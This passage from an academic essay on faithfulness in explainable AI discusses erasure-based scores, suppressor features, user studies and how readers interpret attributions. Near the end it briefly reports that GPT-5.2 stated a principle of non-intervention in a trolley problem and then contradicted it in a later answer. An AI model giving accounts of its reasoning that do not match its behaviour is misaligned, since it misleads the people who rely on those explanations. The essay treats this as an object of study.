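Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight scores judge an explanation by the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs, but differ in what they take the explanation to claim, which inputs they check the claim against and how they combine the results. A separate argument supports the same conclusion. Only a definite claim can be accurate, and neither a rationale nor an attribution is one. "Short history, delinquency" could mean that the risk score depends on these two features or that these two are enough to produce most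 of it. The first claim describes the credit model better than the second. For the rationale "delinquency, inquiries", the second claim describes the model better. Comprehensiveness tests the first kind of claim and sufficiency tests the second, so they rank the two rationales in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for the claim it tests.

If the scores instead came from rival concepts, two researchers who agreed on what a rationale claimed would still disagree on how to test it. It is hard to see what they could disagree about when the claim is "without these two features the score would fall furthest", since either of them could test it by removing each pair of features in turn and checking which removal lowers the score most.

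But the agreement arises partly because the framework admits only assessments based on the model's outputs, so the eight could not include a rival concept based on the model's internals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one such concept, explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's steps to match the model's internal mechanisms. The paper distinguishes it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model.

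In the small credit model, one lender's software might multiply history by utilisation, while another's looks up the answer in a list of all 16 possible applications. "The model multiplies these two features" is true of the first program and false of the second, although their outputs are always the same. No score in Shanklin and colleagues' framework could tell the two programs apart, even if a tester specified it completely. Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint about secret decisions is partly about this kind of difference, since it concerns the order of the steps inside the model. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, where it is convincing. Across the whole field, there are at least two concepts of faithfulness, and the behavioural one is incomplete.

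Their framework also does not clearly separate open details from plain error. Tomsett and colleagues found that the best heatmap method changed when they filled deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of reference may be either a detail to settle or a source of error, depending on the setting. Asking what readers take the explanation to say helps to tell the two apart. Nobody reads a heatmap as a claim about grey patches, so a result that depends on the colour of the patches is an error. But a lender who compares applicants with a borderline case instead of a spotless one changes what they learn, so that choice is a detail to settle.

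Shanklin and colleagues choose among the remaining options by considering the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. In their study of credit notices, these considerations favoured a reference near the approval line but did not settle how to treat joint effects.

### Which test should come first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think researchers should define the problem mathematically before they design an explanation or a test. Their main argument concerns suppressors, features that carry no information about the thing predicted but help the model to interpret another feature. In their example, age is a suppressor because it is unrelated to a disease, but blood pressure, which may be related to the disease, rises with age.

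Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 20 points above a healthy young adult's, and 15 of those points are normal for the patient's age. A good model subtracts those 15 points and outputs 5. With the young adult as the reference, the Shapley values are 20 for pressure and −15 for age. A doctor could easily conclude from the −15 that old age protects against the disease.

Neither kind of test would correct the doctor. Resetting age to its reference value raises the output from 5 to 20, which seems to confirm that age matters. An expert who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject the explanation, or the model, although both are correct. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient all give importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this may depend on the value function.

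The explanation in this example is faithful, but the doctor draws a mistaken conclusion about patients. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating faithfulness as a fact about what a model computes and arguing that it does not justify conclusions about the world. Haufe and colleagues reply, in effect, that people want explanations in order to draw such conclusions. They would start by finding out what users need to know, turn that into a formal definition, and only then design methods, analyse them and test them on artificial data with known answers. They expect several definitions of a correct explanation, one for each kind of need.

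Haufe and colleagues are closer to the reader-based proposals than their title suggests, because their first step involves people. They also admit that no formal check can show whether a definition captures what users meant, and they recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines. Their position implies that a method will serve its purpose if it solves the right formal problem. But in the experiment with hidden bumps in curves, many people could not predict the classifier well even when they saw the best heatmaps, which were correct by construction.

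Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal and argue that it can be called explainable only after someone confirms that the recipient received and understood it. Short texts and plain language do not guarantee understanding, and even experts who helped to design an explanation method can be badly overconfident about how well they understand it. If Suh and colleagues are right, scores computed without people will be poor guides to what people learn, as Colin and colleagues found with heatmaps.

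Haufe and colleagues object that user studies have their own errors. People may accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is right, and they may adapt their judgement to a wrong explanation. The quality of existing studies is also a problem, since 13 of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues identified did not report how many people took part. Even a good study shows only whether people understood an explanation well enough for a particular task, and Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals showed how much results can change with the task.

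A third group would therefore define the task first. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, and want researchers to test whether explanations help with particular jobs, such as finding faults in a model. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By its classification, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. Even if the last two groups did not overlap, at least three in five of the papers that claimed to test faithfulness had neither a definition nor a user study. These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on only 88% of a sample of 25 answers.

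*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives this view a mathematical form. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the possible facts and a payoff for each combination, such as performing a biopsy on a patient who has the disease. The researcher then calculates the best average payoff possible with perfect use of the patient's data, and the best possible without any data on that patient. The difference is the most that any explanation could add. In an example with hospital records it was 0.12, about a quarter of the payoff without data. If the difference is tiny, there is no point in testing explanations on that task. Otherwise the researcher estimates how much of the gain people achieve without the explanation, then measures how much they achieve with it.

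By this calculation, an explanation computed from the patient's data and the model's output cannot help a perfect reasoner, because it adds no information to them. Explanations can help only people who fail to extract everything from the data, and how much they help depends on those failures. On this position, gains should be small wherever people already use the information well, however faithful the explanation. The position also allows an unfaithful explanation that improves decisions, such as one from the imaginary system that highlights punctuation marks when it is wrong. Such an explanation is acceptable to a user who only wants good decisions. It is useless to a user who wants to contest them, but this counts against it only if the researcher includes contesting among the tasks.

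Subhash and colleagues suggest a practical compromise between these positions, in which researchers use formal scores to weed out bad methods before testing the rest on people. This works only if researchers know which properties the task requires. A loan applicant is harmed by an explanation that lists a feature whose change would not affect the decision. A scientist looking for protein interactions can discard false leads, but loses more when the explanation omits a true one. Researchers should therefore not use the same formal score to screen explanations for both.

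### When readers differ

If faithfulness depends on what readers understand, one explanation could be faithful for the actuary and unfaithful for the applicant. The best reply to the objection that this makes faithfulness a matter of opinion is that readers differ only in what they take the explanation to claim. Once a reader has taken "short history: 2" to mean a fall of 2 points, whether that is true depends only on the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) similarly applies Jacovi and Goldberg's demand only to interpretations, on the ground that the raw evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it.

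This reply requires someone to decide whose reading counts. A lender accused of misleading applicants could appeal to the actuary's reading instead. Shanklin and colleagues' appeal to rules and purposes helps, since a notice exists to inform the applicant. Where an explanation has several audiences, a tester would have to report a result for each. Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensors, the passenger wants to know why it swerved, and a court wants to know who is responsible. Two of them would probably misread a single text written for all three.

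Developers could also try to change how readers interpret an explanation. A lender could explain that the 2 is half of a joint effect, which would correct the applicant's understanding without changing the number. Jacovi and Goldberg redesign the model instead, because they assume that developers control the model and not the reader. Both approaches are possible, and which works better is an empirical question. Results from teaching readers and changing the display are mixed. Replacing coloured words with bars removed the distortion from word length but left most of the others. Han and colleagues taught doctors what a low F-score meant, but the doctors still put more trust in a model whose highlights matched their medical knowledge. Teaching seems more promising for analysts who see explanations daily than for an applicant who receives one letter.

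Letting readers test the model on other inputs may help more. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a classifier that labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive and highlights "Mexican". The highlight doesn't show why the word matters, so some readers will assume that the nationality matters and others that any food word would have the same effect. Readers can find out by trying "Best Indian" and "Best fish", but only if they have access to the model, which a refused applicant rarely has.

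The proposals differ most over readings that are persuasive but false. For Jacovi and Goldberg, these always fail because the model does not behave as the reader supposes. They add that an explainer who aims to persuade has a different goal from a reader who wants to understand. Their 2022 paper with three others has a looser standard, under which an explanation succeeds if the reader's picture of the model is coherent, meaning that further observations do not contradict it. Faithfulness is useful for this but not necessary.

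GPT-5.2's answer to the trolley problem shows how much the standard depends on "further observations". Its stated principle of not intervening was coherent with its first answer, but its answer to the second question contradicted that principle. Jacovi and colleagues would say that the explanation had succeeded only until then. They accept that success depends on how hard someone looks for contradictions, and leave society or regulators to decide how hard is enough. A reader who sees a single decision can't find a contradiction, so for that reader the standard rules out almost nothing unless someone else looks for contradictions.

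A formal score can explicitly include a reading of the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how likely a language model's explanations are to present each concept in a question, such as a patient's age, as an influence on the answer. It then compares this likelihood with the concept's measured effect on the answer. The result depends on who judges what an explanation presents as an influence. A language model acting as the judge may read an explanation differently from a person, as Hong and Roth's comparison of students with automated judges showed.

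Unlike the others, the reader-based view predicts that a formal score will track what people learn when its comparisons match how they read the explanation, and not otherwise. Yeh and colleagues' small picture experiment fits this prediction but cannot confirm it. A proper test would ask people what they take an attribution to mean, build a score from their answers, and check whether it predicts their accuracy on new inputs better than the standard scores do. If the new score did no better, readers' interpretations would explain much less of the divergence than Jacovi and Goldberg suppose.
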